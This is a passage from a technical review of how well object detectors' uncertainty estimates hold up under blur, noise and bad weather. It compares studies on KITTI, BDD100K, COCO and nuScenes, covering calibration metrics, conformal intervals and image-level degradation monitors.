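Recalibrating the uncertainty and dividing it by box size mattered more than anything else. Without these steps, the method removed at most 15% of false detections on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K. Deleting 5% of all detections at random would have removed 5% of the false ones, so the raw spread was worse than chance on BDD100K. This is probably because large boxes have large spreads in pixels and are usually correct. The same effect may explain why Feng and colleagues found so little separation in most of their versions, since they did not report dividing the spread by box size for that test.

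The search gave epistemic localisation uncertainty a weight of 0.03 on KITTI and zero on BDD100K, compared with 1.00 and 0.72 for aleatoric localisation uncertainty. Entropy got 0.16 and 0.06. Weights are hard to compare when the quantities have different scales, so entropy's small weight doesn't mean that it contributes little. Leaving out dropout changed the removal rate by less than two points, which is better evidence that epistemic uncertainty adds little. Dropout also raised the processing time from 35 to 190 milliseconds per image. Loss attenuation alone took 32 milliseconds.

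Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues assume that false detections come mainly from noisy images and not from a lack of training images, so their result may not show that a car can do without epistemic uncertainty. The assumption is plausible when the test images resemble the training images. They also tested the BDD100K detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, and epistemic uncertainty again got a weight of zero. This extends the finding to unusual objects but not to strong blur.

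Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues kept 95% of correct detections by construction, because they set the cut-off using the labels of the same images on which they measured the removal rate. A car has to apply a fixed cut-off to unlabelled images, so it may not keep 95%. If blur raised the uncertainty of every box, a cut-off chosen on sharp images might delete 300 of 1,000 correct detections instead of 50. If blur made the boxes worse without changing their uncertainty, the cut-off would not remove the bad boxes.

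### Missed objects and missing labels

Deleting detections can't recover an object that the detector missed, because the method only considers boxes the detector has produced. Recall after deletion is i times the recall before it, so a budget of 95% lowers recall by 5%, as in the table. (The recall formula in the 2024 study omits the newly missed objects from the denominator, which would give 0.826 instead of 0.792, although its F1 formula includes them.) If blur had lowered recall from 0.83 to 0.50, deletion would lower it to 0.475, even if the 95% budget held exactly.

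A detector normally discards many candidate boxes because their confidence is low. Software could lower the confidence threshold to keep more of them, then use uncertainty to remove the false boxes this lets in. The combination might well find more pedestrians than the original settings, but the lower threshold would be what recovered them. Uncertainty would only keep the extra false alarms to a tolerable number. An object that produced no usable candidate box would still be missed.

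Deleting an uncertain box is also a strange choice when driving, because the car then treats a possible pedestrian as empty road. Keeping the box and leaving more room around it would use the same uncertainty more safely.

Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) met the same limit in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, where they used one detector's output on unlabelled driving images as training labels for a second. Filtering that output by confidence or uncertainty removed false labels but did not restore objects the first detector had missed, so they estimated the share of missing detections in each image from confidence scores and class rarity, and dropped images where it was too high. They also treated a detection as reliable if it survived when the image was blurred, flipped or made noisy, which uses sensitivity to blur itself as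 a sign of uncertainty.

Measured errors also depend on the quality of the labels used to judge a detector. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, relabelled 97 images from KITTI's validation split. They removed 41 of the original 566 boxes and added 430, nearly all of them cars that were distant, heavily occluded or cut off by the image border. EfficientDet's boxes fit the new labels slightly better than the original KITTI boxes did, with a mean IoU of 86.9% compared with 84.7%.

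Unlabelled cars could distort the removal rate of 72%. At KITTI's ratio of 2%, about 525 correct detections would come with about ten false ones. If the detector had found ten of the 430 unlabelled cars, they could account for all of its apparent errors. Such cars are small or half hidden, so their detections tend to have high uncertainty, and the method would delete them early. The evaluation would count each deletion as a success, even though the car was real.

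The relabelled images were also used in the 2026 study to test a way of using uncertainty without deleting anything. In the test, 120 people corrected EfficientDet's boxes on KITTI images, and half of them saw the boxes coloured on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). Their corrected boxes had a mean IoU of 89.0%, against 88.3% for the group without colours, and they took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7. The gain in accuracy was small. After adjustment for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, it was no longer statistically significant over all images, but it remained significant on images of medium and high difficulty. People without colours tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the uncertain ones alone.

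The colours also made people less likely to correct boxes with low estimated uncertainty. This saves time if the estimates are reliable. But if blur shifted a box without raising its estimated uncertainty, the box would stay blue, and the person checking it would be more likely to leave it uncorrected.

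## Controlled tests of the uncertainty of individual detections

To test whether blur makes a detector less certain about a particular box, researchers have to corrupt labelled images by a known amount and rerun the same detector on them. Three such tests use COCO photographs or nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras around the car. A fourth study takes detectors trained on KITTI or Cityscapes and tests them on BDD100K and on synthetic fog and rain. Becker and colleagues also measured calibration on corrupted BDD100K images in their work on warnings about whole images.

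### Rising, ranking and matching the error

A paper that reports a good response to corruption may mean that uncertainty goes up, that it still ranks good boxes above bad ones, or that its size matches the error. A detector can manage one of these without the others. Suppose it estimates the rear edge of four cars, first in a sharp image and then in a blurred one (all values in pixels):

| Car | Error, sharp | Predicted σ, sharp | Error, blurred | Predicted σ, blurred |
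|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 18 | 7 |

Blur increases the uncertainty of every box, raising each σ by one pixel. The σ values also rank the boxes decently. If an error above 10 pixels makes a box bad, B and D are bad, and the bad box has the larger σ in three of the four pairs of a good and a bad box, which gives an AUROC of 75%. But the σ values are far too small. The recalibration formula given earlier would multiply every blurred σ by 2.2. Without that correction, a car that kept a margin of two σ would be safe with A and C but would misjudge B and D.

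Conversely, a detector that gave all four blurred cars a σ of 11.7 pixels would have the right amount of uncertainty on average, but its σ values would not distinguish A from D.

### Whether uncertainty goes up

In the Heidelberg University master's thesis *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, Mielke (2025) measured how uncertainty changes as corruption gets stronger. The detector was YOLOv8n, a small one-stage model, with an extra output that predicts the variance of each box. Mielke trained 20 copies on COCO as a deep ensemble, and separately trained versions with dropout, which ran 20 times on each image. The test images were COCO validation photographs with Gaussian noise, motion blur, pixelation or a change in brightness, each at five levels. Mielke treated boxes from different networks as the same object if their IoU was at least 0.5, and included an object in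 the results only if at least half of the networks had found it.

Under Gaussian noise, the ensemble's predicted box variance rose by about 45%, and so did both parts of its class uncertainty (the average entropy of the networks and the disagreement between them). Disagreement about box position rose until noise level 3, then fell as the noise increased further. Brightness changes, which harmed detection much less, raised the ensemble's uncertainties by 7 to 10%. With dropout, uncertainty rose more steeply and steadily under motion blur than under noise or brightness changes.

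Dropout in the detection head, at a rate of 30% or more, produced about as much disagreement as the ensemble. Dropout in earlier layers mostly produced too little, probably because later layers smoothed out the random changes. A study that finds dropout insensitive to blur may therefore have tested only an ineffective placement.

The number of detections is more revealing than any of the uncertainty curves. These figures come from a single network without dropout:

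| Corruption | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean box size, clean to level 5 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 4.88 | 2.90 | 1.99 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 214 to 406 |
| Motion blur | 4.88 | 3.62 | 2.65 | 1.69 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 214 to 506 |
| Pixelation | 4.88 | 4.22 | 4.12 | 2.76 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 214 to 234 |

At the strongest noise, the detector outputs 0.08 boxes per image, or about 400 across the validation set of 5,000 photographs. At the strongest motion blur, it outputs 15% as many boxes as on clean images. The detector loses small objects first, so the average uncertainty at level 5 covers a different and easier set of objects than the average on clean images. Mielke suspects that this survivorship bias explains why disagreement falls under strong noise. The rule that half of the networks must agree probably adds to the bias, because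 it removes the objects on which the networks disagree most.

Survivorship can also raise the measured uncertainty. Mielke measured variance without dividing by object size, and large boxes tend to have large spreads. If σ were always the same share of a box's size, the growth in box size from 214 to 506 pixels under motion blur would by itself multiply the variance by 5.6. Some of the rise in box uncertainty under blur may therefore come only from which objects were still detected. Averages over all detections can't separate this effect from a real rise in uncertainty, but following the same objects across blur levels would.

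The rise that Harakeh and Waslander found on photographs of unfamiliar classes also appeared, though smaller, on photographs of familiar classes from another collection (OpenImages).

Examiners have read Mielke's master's thesis, but it reports one student's implementation, and Mielke warns that better dropout settings may exist and that the extra variance output lowered the detector's accuracy. The detection counts are simple measurements, and they fit the large AP losses in other corruption tests. The preference for ensembles over dropout has weaker support, because Mielke treated the ensemble as the reference and judged dropout by how closely it followed, without comparing the uncertainty of either with the actual errors. Mielke also counted more uncertainty under corruption as better, but did not check whether the more uncertain boxes were less accurate.

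### Whether it still ranks good boxes above bad ones

Hofstätter (2025) studies ranking in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien funded by the Austrian internet foundation's netidee programme. Hofstätter trained YOLO11n, another small one-stage detector, on either Cityscapes or KITTI, then tested it on BDD100K, nuImages (labelled camera images related to nuScenes), and versions of Cityscapes with synthetic fog and rain.

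The thesis compares four sources of uncertainty. The baseline simply reinterprets the class scores of the unmodified detector. The ensemble has three detection heads, and the dropout version runs its head 15 times. The last version uses evidential learning, which trains the network to output, in a single pass, how much evidence it has for its class prediction. The AUROC shows how well each separates correct from false detections after training on KITTI:

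| Method | Foggy Cityscapes | Rainy Cityscapes | BDD100K | nuImages | Images per second on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 21.0 |
| Evidential learning | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 19.0 |
| Ensemble of heads | 78.5% | 82.4% | 81.1% | 75.6% | 16.2 |
| Dropout | 80.0% | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 6.8 |

The ordinary scores did best on every dataset, and the two methods that needed the most computation did worst. Training on Cityscapes gave similar results. On BDD100K, a cut-off that kept 95% of the KITTI-trained baseline's correct detections removed 43% of its false ones. That is close to the 38% that Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues removed there, although the overlap rules and detectors differ too much for an exact comparison.

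The result is weaker evidence about deep ensembles than it seems, because Hofstätter froze the rest of the network and trained only the parts that produce classes and uncertainty. The three heads therefore receive identical features, and if fog removes a pedestrian's outline from those features, all three lose it. Twenty separately trained networks, as in Mielke's thesis, can disagree more. Hofstätter also notes that many settings remain untested, and that a change of weather or city may mainly increase aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves little for methods aimed at epistemic uncertainty to detect.

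The AUROC of 90% covers only the objects that the detector reported, and the KITTI-trained baseline had a recall of only 12% on BDD100K. Recall was probably low partly because KITTI doesn't label buses, motorcycles or traffic lights, all of which count in BDD100K.

The evidence is indirect for blur and noise because Hofstätter added neither. The comparison also has no score on clear Cityscapes images, so it can't show how much the fog worsened the ranking. As a diploma thesis with one set of implementations, it would be weak evidence on its own that ensembles and dropout are useless. It is more convincing because Feng and colleagues also found little benefit from either method on BDD100K, and Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found little from dropout. A team that wants to rank detections under changed conditions should at least check that its method beats the confidence score.

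### Whether its size matches the error

Harakeh and Waslander ran an early test of detection uncertainty on corrupted images. They gave DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN a variance output and trained each with three objectives: the negative log-likelihood, the energy score, and direct moment matching, which pushes the predicted variance towards the squared error of each box. They trained all nine detectors on ordinary COCO images. They then applied 18 corruption types in rotation to the 5,000 validation images, at levels 1, 3 and 5. Each type therefore affected only about 280 images, and the results pool all 18 types, so there is no separate finding for blur or noise.

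The study scored correct boxes separately from badly placed ones, which had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. It used likelihood and an energy score for the box distributions, and likelihood and a Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth) for the class probabilities. The box and class predictions got worse under corruption for both correct and badly placed boxes.

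Since larger errors worsen the likelihood even when σ keeps pace with them, the test leaves open how much of the loss was overconfidence.

The ranking of the methods in this test also depends heavily on the score used. On the correct boxes in corrupted images, the DETR trained with the likelihood had a better likelihood than the one trained with the energy score, but a much worse energy score. Both results arose because the likelihood-trained DETR predicted wide spreads. These were appropriate for badly placed boxes, on which even its energy score was slightly better. Moment matching erred the other way, with the narrowest spreads, which hardly affected its energy score but made its likelihood much worse. A paper that reports only one of the scores can make almost any width of spread look good. Harakeh and Waslander recommend reporting both.

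Calibration errors on OpenImages, whose photographs differ naturally from COCO's, give a hint of what happens to spreads that start out too wide. The calibration error of the boxes fell from 0.051 on COCO to 0.033 on OpenImages for the DETR trained with the likelihood, but rose from 0.007 to 0.017 for the one trained with the energy score. The fall is what one would expect if box errors had grown closer to the size of overly wide spreads, although the new photographs also had different annotators. The shift was also mild, since the energy-trained detector lost less than one point of mAP, far less than it would under strong blur.

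### Correcting the size with a measure of familiarity

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report motion blur separately in *Query2Uncertainty*. They used PETR, a transformer detector that takes the six nuScenes camera images and places three-dimensional boxes around objects near the car. An extra output predicts a variance for each box's position and size, and a similar quantity for its direction. They tested it using MultiCorrupt, which corrupts the camera images at three severity levels. The corruptions are snow, fog, motion blur, brightness and darkness, none of which is listed as noise.

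Ordinary recalibration applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar images. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to make it adapt. PETR describes each possible object by a list of 256 numbers. They collected these lists for correct detections in the training images and fitted a model of how densely they fill the space of possible lists. A new object in a sparse region is unlike anything the detector got right in training, so its uncertainty should go up. After the ordinary recalibration, the method multiplies each variance by

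1 + γ · tanh(s · d)

where d is the number of standard deviations between the object's density and the average in the calibration set, s is fitted on that set, and γ limits the correction. For PETR's box uncertainties γ is 0.3, so the variance can change by at most 30% and σ can grow by at most 14%. If blur doubled the position errors, this correction could supply only a small part of the increase. The limit isn't the whole explanation for the small gains, however, because raising γ to 0.4 made almost no difference under corruption.

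The calibration set was 40% of the nuScenes validation data, without corruption, and the rest was the test set. The class figures below are the expected calibration error of the confidence scores. The position figures are the miscalibration area, which is the average gap, over all interval widths, between the share of true positions that an interval should contain and the share it does contain. Both are percentages averaged over object classes, confidence thresholds and, where applicable, severity levels.

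| Uncertainty and correction | Clean | Mean of five corruptions | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, uncorrected | 8.6 | 13.0 | not given |
| Class, isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Class, density-aware isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Position, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Position, rescaled | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Position, density-aware rescaling | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

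Recalibrating on clean images removed 61% of the position miscalibration on clean images and 29% under motion blur. The correction could have made calibration under blur worse, but it did not do so here, at least on average.

The density-aware step added very little under blur. It improved calibration by about a tenth of a percentage point for position and not at all for box size. For class, it reduced the error with one of three recalibration methods (temperature scaling, from 9.3% to 8.8%) and slightly increased it with the other two. A variant of the class measure that also accounts for position accuracy improved with all three. Beemelmanns and colleagues present the method as a consistent improvement under distribution shift, which is true of its average class and position errors over the five corruptions. However, much of the gain in class calibration came from dark images, and the gain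 under motion blur was much smaller. The correction also helped more than it did under blur when they trained and calibrated PETR in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it cut the class error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

The position figures under blur are surprisingly good. If the errors were normally distributed and every σ were too small by the same factor, a miscalibration area of 3.6% would mean that each σ was only about 11% too small. In the invented example of a σ of 5 pixels for errors of 12, the area would be 25%. But the measure covers only detections whose centre lies within two metres of a labelled object, so it omits the worst boxes and every missed object. Averaging over three severity levels could also hide a larger failure at the strongest. Distance is hard to judge even from sharp camera images, so PETR's errors probably start out large and blur may add relatively little. A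 detector can place an edge in a sharp two-dimensional KITTI image to within a few pixels, so blur could increase that error by a larger proportion.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested a deep ensemble of six networks and dropout with six passes, but only on clean images. Position miscalibration was 28.9% for the ensemble and 35.9% for dropout, compared with 4.4% for the uncorrected variance output, and the ensemble's mAP was five points lower than the single detector's. The main difficulty was grouping the boxes that belonged to the same object, because traffic cones and barriers stand so close together that the grouping step merged neighbouring ones. Both methods also estimated uncertainty only from the disagreement between boxes, without a predicted variance, and Feng and colleagues had already found that such estimates can be far smaller than the errors. The comparison is a reason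 for caution about using these methods in crowded scenes, but it doesn't show how they respond to blur.

### Boxes with a stated coverage rate

Blur can reduce the coverage of conformal prediction intervals below the rate they were calibrated for. For example, if the errors on sharp images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, calibrating for 90% coverage gives an interval of 6.6 pixels either side of the predicted edge. If blur triples the errors and the interval stays the same, it contains the true edge only 42% of the time.

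A common refinement makes the interval proportional to the predicted σ, so that uncertain boxes get wider intervals. If σ rises from 4 to 5 pixels under blur, the interval widens to 8.2 pixels and coverage recovers to 51%, still well below the promised 90%. σ would have to rise to 12 pixels to restore the full rate.

Under the same simple assumptions, the motion-blur figure for PETR would suggest spreads that are 11% too small. A nominal 90% interval would then still cover 86%. The difference between 86% and 51% comes entirely from how well the detector's σ increases with its errors, which the conformal step does not improve. Calibrating separately on blurred images would restore the stated rate for blur of the same kind and strength, if the car could detect which frames were blurred.

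## Controlled tests of warnings about a whole image

If a detector misses a pedestrian, it reports no box for the pedestrian and therefore no uncertainty. This is common under strong degradation. Mielke's detector, for example, returned almost no boxes under the strongest Gaussian noise. An empty list of detections doesn't show whether the road was empty or noise had ruined the frame, and better calibration of reported boxes doesn't help when the detector reports none.

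One remedy is to score the whole image and issue a warning when the score passes a threshold. The car could then slow down, take another picture or run one of the restoration networks described earlier. Researchers have tested two kinds of score on artificially corrupted images. One pools the uncertainties of the detections, and the other measures how far the image's features lie from those of clean images.

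### Pooling detections into one score

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, looked for a pooled score that works with any detector. They used 1 minus each detection's confidence score as its uncertainty, then tried several ways of combining these values.

The choice matters because detectors often output up to 100 boxes per image, most of them with very low scores. ATSS, a one-stage detector, produced an average of 86 boxes on COCO photographs with about seven objects each. Suppose a detector trained on street scenes gives three cars in a street image confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and adds 97 useless boxes with scores of 0.05. On a close-up of a beetle, it produces three boxes with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and seven more with scores of 0.05. The table shows the pooled uncertainty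 for these two invented images. Its last column gives real results for how well each score, using Faster R-CNN, separated BDD100K images from foreign images, which contain none of the classes the detector was looking for.

| Pooling method | Street | Beetle | AUROC, BDD100K against foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all uncertainties | 92.5 | 9.1 | 27.1% |
| Mean of all uncertainties | 0.92 | 0.91 | 84.1% |
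| Mean of the three most certain detections | 0.10 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Most certain detection only | 0.05 | 0.70 | 96.0% |

The sum mostly reflects the number of useless boxes, so the street gets a far higher uncertainty than the beetle. The mean is nearly the same for both. The three most certain detections show whether the detector found anything it recognised, and Oksuz and colleagues chose this method for the rest of their study.

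They also pooled box uncertainties from two versions of Faster R-CNN that predict a variance for each coordinate. On everyday photographs, these scores had an AUROC of 85 to 88%, compared with 94% for the confidence score. One reason they suggest is that the classifier also trains on candidate boxes that match no object, which can outnumber matched boxes by about a thousand to one. The classifier is therefore trained extensively to give low scores to unfamiliar things. The variance output gets no such training because it uses only matched boxes.

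Pooling doesn't fully solve the problem of missed objects. If a frame contains three large, nearby cars and blur erases a distant pedestrian, the three most certain detections are the cars, and the image's uncertainty score stays low. An image with no detections needs a special rule, so Oksuz and colleagues gave it a very large uncertainty, which guarantees an alarm. This rule catches a frame ruined by noise, but a sharp picture of an empty road would also trigger the alarm.

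### Accepting and rejecting BDD100K images

For the driving part of the study, Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and ATSS on nuImages to find vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. They tested both detectors on 45,000 BDD100K images, on three corrupted copies of each image at severity levels 1, 3 and 5, and on 110,000 non-driving images of house numbers, animals and household objects. Each copy had one of 15 corruptions, chosen at random. Seven of these are types of blur or noise, but the results pool all 15.

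The detector had to accept or reject each image before reporting any boxes. The rules were:

- It should accept clean images and corrupted images at levels 1 and 3. If it rejects one, every object in the image counts as missed.
- It may accept or reject images at level 5. A rejected image carries no penalty, because the corruption may have left too little to see.
- It should reject foreign images.

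Choosing the threshold was difficult because the nuImages validation set has no foreign images. Oksuz and colleagues made substitutes by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images, then picked the threshold that best separated the substitutes from the originals. With this threshold, Faster R-CNN accepted 94% of the clean BDD100K images and rejected 88% of the foreign ones. A threshold set simply to accept 95% of the validation images rejected only 69% of the foreign ones.

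A threshold chosen this way responds to the absence of recognisable objects, which is different from poor image quality. The rules also penalise a detector for rejecting any clean BDD100K image, on the assumption that it can handle clean images. Faster R-CNN had an AP of 55.0% on nuImages but only 23.2% on the clean BDD100K images, many of which show night or bad weather. Corruption lowered this to 19.8% at level 1, 12.8% at level 3 and 7.2% at level 5. AP therefore fell by 32 points with the change of dataset, twice the further fall from the strongest corruption.

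### How calibration can improve while detection gets worse

Oksuz and colleagues scored the accepted images with two measures that take box position into account. The localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) resembles the ECE described earlier, but a confidence score now has to match the share of correct detections multiplied by their mean IoU:

LaECE = Σ (Nₜ / N) · |mean score in bin t − share correct in bin t · mean IoU of correct boxes in bin t|

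The calculation uses 25 bins for each class and then averages over classes. If 90% of the boxes in a bin are correct and the correct ones have a mean IoU of 0.8, the ideal score is 0.72.

The localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) measures detection quality, and lower values are better:

LRP = [false + missed + Σ (1 − q)] / (correct + false + missed), with q = (IoU − 0.1) / 0.9

The sum is over the correct detections. A box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.1, which is very lenient, but a badly placed box still adds to the error. Each false detection and each missed object adds 1 to the numerator.

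Among the five detections in the report's first example, box B now counts as correct and only D is false. With the same two bins, the LaECE is 0.12. The four correct boxes contribute 1.04 to the numerator and D contributes 1, so the LRP is 2.04 / 5 = 0.41.

Before the test, Oksuz and colleagues recalibrated the confidence scores on nuImages with a linear regression trained to predict the IoU for a correct box and zero for a false one. On clean BDD100K images, this cut Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 26.5% to about 10%. The table gives the results of the full test in per cent. The everyday photographs come from Objects365, and the detectors tested on them were trained on COCO.

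| Detector and test images | LaECE, clean | LaECE, corrupted | LRP, clean | LRP, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 9.5 | 7.2 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ATSS, BDD100K | 8.8 | 6.8 | 71.5 | 81.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, everyday photographs | 17.3 | 18.1 | 74.9 | 84.4 |
| Deformable DETR, everyday photographs | 16.4 | 17.9 | 72.3 | 81.9 |

On BDD100K, corruption increased the detection error by about ten points but lowered the calibration error by about two. The reason becomes clearer when the average rates for Faster R-CNN are converted into counts for 1,000 labelled objects:

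| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 419 | 253 |
| False detections | 64 | 35 |
| Missed objects | 581 | 747 |
| Share correct · mean IoU | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LRP | 72% | 83% |

(The clean LRP differs slightly from the published 73.1% because the study averages over classes.)

Corruption removed 166 of the 419 correct detections, but the remaining boxes were about as reliable as before. Precision went from 87% to 88%, and the mean IoU of the correct boxes went from 74% to 73%. An average confidence score of 0.64, the product of precision and mean IoU, would therefore suit both sets of images. Like ECE, LaECE excludes missed objects, whereas LRP counts each one as an error.

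This explains why calibration need not get worse, but not why it improved. The scores of the remaining boxes may have moved closer to the ideal value. The improvement doesn't seem to be general, since calibration got slightly worse on the everyday photographs, where Faster R-CNN's precision also fell, from 52% to 48%.

The permitted rejections make the results on corrupted images look better than they would if the detector had to process every image. A detector rejects the images on which it has no confident detections, and a rejected level 5 image is left out of both measures. At levels 1 and 3, all the objects in a rejected image count as misses in LRP, but the image adds no boxes to LaECE. Rejection can therefore raise the detection error while the calibration error is computed on an easier set of boxes.

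The confidence threshold for individual boxes also affects the results. Oksuz and colleagues chose the threshold for each class that gave the lowest LRP on nuImages. This usually balances misses against false alarms, but on clean BDD100K images the detector missed 58% of objects while only 13% of its boxes were false. The threshold was too strict for BDD100K, and some of the missed objects probably had a box that fell just below it. A lower threshold might recover them, but it would also let in more uncertain boxes and perhaps raise LaECE.

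A low calibration error is also easy to produce artificially. Oksuz and colleagues padded Faster R-CNN's output on COCO up to 500 boxes per image, using one-pixel dummy boxes with a confidence score of zero. The dummies are perfectly calibrated because they are certain to be wrong and their score is zero. They lowered LaECE from 15.1% to 0.9% and left AP unchanged at 39.9%, while LRP rose from 86.5% to 99.2%. Researchers often judge calibration methods by a calibration error together with AP. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues criticise this practice in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*.

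The study combines calibration and detection quality into one score, the harmonic mean of 1 − LaECE and 1 − LRP. The score is low if either term is low, so good calibration cannot hide poor detection. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, it fell from 41.5% on clean images to 28.8% on corrupted ones.

### Measuring the distance from a clean image

A warning that depends on detections fails when there are few of them. Becker and colleagues propose a monitor that instead uses the detector's internal feature maps, which exist even if the image produces no boxes. They call the arrangement of features that the monitor learns a degradation manifold.

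The monitor takes feature maps from several stages of the detector's base network. Early stages respond to fine texture, which blur and noise change directly, and later stages respond to larger structures. A small additional network condenses these maps into one vector, a list of numbers that defines an arrow from a fixed origin. The vector is scaled to a length of 1, so only its direction varies.

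The aim of training is to make this direction depend on the damage to the image and not on its content. Becker and colleagues took COCO photographs and applied random sequences of degradations, such as a blur followed by noise and compression. Two images with the same sequence form a pair, even if one shows a kitchen and the other a street. Training turns the arrows of a pair towards each other and away from the arrows of all other images in the batch. This is contrastive learning, and the loss for an image a with partner b is

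loss = −ln [ exp(cos(a, b) / T) / Σ exp(cos(a, k) / T) ]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, the sum runs over b and all the other images k, and T is a constant. Suppose T is 0.5 and a has a cosine of 0.9 with its partner, and 0.3 and 0.1 with two other images. The loss is 0.41. If the cosine of 0.3 were also 0.9, the monitor would be confusing two kinds of damage, and the loss would rise to 0.79.

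The training batches also include harder comparisons, in which the monitor has to distinguish a degraded image from a version with lower resolution but much of the same content. Becker and colleagues made this version by cutting out the central half of the image and enlarging it to full size. Without these comparisons, the monitor's AUROC at level 5 dropped from 97.1% to 91.5%.

Contrastive training doesn't indicate which direction represents a clean image. So halfway through training, Becker and colleagues began averaging the arrows of undamaged COCO images, and they used this average as the reference. The warning score of a new image is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the reference. An angle of 10 degrees gives a score of 0.015, and 60 degrees gives 0.5.

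The monitor added 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 milliseconds that YOLOv10-m takes to process an image. Becker and colleagues kept it as a separate branch because a detector should find the same car with or without grain, so its features should change little when grain is added, whereas the monitor needs features that change a lot. When they trained one network for both tasks on a small set of COCO images of people, it detected people less well than a network trained only for detection.

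### Results on COCO and KITTI

Becker and colleagues tested how well various scores separate clean COCO images from corrupted copies. The detector-based scores in the table come from detectors with a variance output and use the same pooling over the three most certain detections as Oksuz and colleagues used. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Score | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
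| Box uncertainty (determinant), RetinaNet | 49.7 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| Box uncertainty (entropy), RetinaNet | 52.7 | 57.7 | 66.5 |
| Classification entropy, Faster R-CNN | 54.7 | 62.8 | 77.6 |
| Confidence score, RetinaNet | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| BRISQUE | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 85.4 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Degradation manifold, YOLOv10-m | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

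The determinant and the entropy are two ways of combining the four predicted variances of a box into one number. Neither worked well, and some box scores were worse than chance. For a DETR trained with the energy score, the AUROC of the determinant fell from 46% at level 1 to 32% at level 5, so the most certain boxes tended to have smaller predicted spreads on badly corrupted images than on clean ones. This could be another case of survivorship, since only the easiest objects are still detected.

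Even BRISQUE, which doesn't use a detector, detected degradation better than every uncertainty score at every level. In this test it scored whole photographs, whereas Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used it on the small regions around detections.

The comparison between the monitor and the uncertainty scores isn't quite fair, because only the monitor was trained on degraded images. The classifier in the table is a better comparison because it uses the same detector features and degraded training images, but learns only to sort images into clean and degraded. It reached 90.2% at level 5, so most of the monitor's advantage over the uncertainty scores seems to come from training on degraded images. Arranging the images by type of damage added another three to seven points.

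The training and test corruptions also overlap, as both include blur, noise and compression, although with different operations and settings. The monitor had an AUROC of at least 99% for every type of ImageNet-C-style blur and noise, even at level 1. The lower averages in the table come from other corruptions, such as brightness changes (55% at level 1) and splashes on the lens (also 55%).

A second set of corruptions, from research on perceived image quality, includes milder blur. At the lowest level, the monitor's AUROC was 49% for motion blur and 48% for Gaussian blur, no better than guessing. At the next level, its AUROC for motion blur rose to 93%. Even level 1 of the ImageNet-C-style blur is evidently conspicuous.

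AUROC covers all thresholds, but a car has to use one. With a threshold that accepts 95% of clean COCO images, the monitor misses 26% of corrupted images at level 1 and 9% at level 5, while RetinaNet's confidence score misses 90% and 53%. The 5% false alarm rate would still be too high for warnings based on single frames, since a camera that takes 30 frames per second would produce 90 false alarms per minute. A car would have to combine the scores of successive frames, but Becker and colleagues haven't tested the monitor on video.

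The monitor also worked on KITTI without further training:

| Test images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 88.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| KITTI | 94.2% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 98.5% |

The values are probably higher on KITTI because its images are uniform. The same cameras recorded all of them in daylight, so the clean images should get similar scores, which makes even a small change easy to detect. COCO photographs come from many cameras, and some were already blurred or compressed before any corruption was added.

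Measuring AUROC on KITTI alone also assumes that the threshold can be chosen for KITTI. Becker and colleagues therefore mixed KITTI with an equal number of COCO images, so that a single threshold had to work for both. The AUROC at level 3 was 93.9%, between the values for the two datasets separately, so the monitor doesn't simply flag a new camera as a fault. Becker and colleagues did not run this test on artificially corrupted images from BDD100K, whose clean frames vary much more than KITTI's.

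### Real rain, snow and fog

Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on real rain in BDD100K by comparing images tagged as clear with images tagged as rainy. They removed by hand all rainy images that showed little more than a wet road. They also used two other driving datasets with bad weather, Seeing Through Fog and DSERT-RoLL. The last column gives results for a version of the monitor that was also trained on synthetic weather effects.

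| Dataset and weather | AUROC, original training | AUROC, with synthetic weather in training |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 65.0% | 88.5% |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 68.9% | 71.9% |
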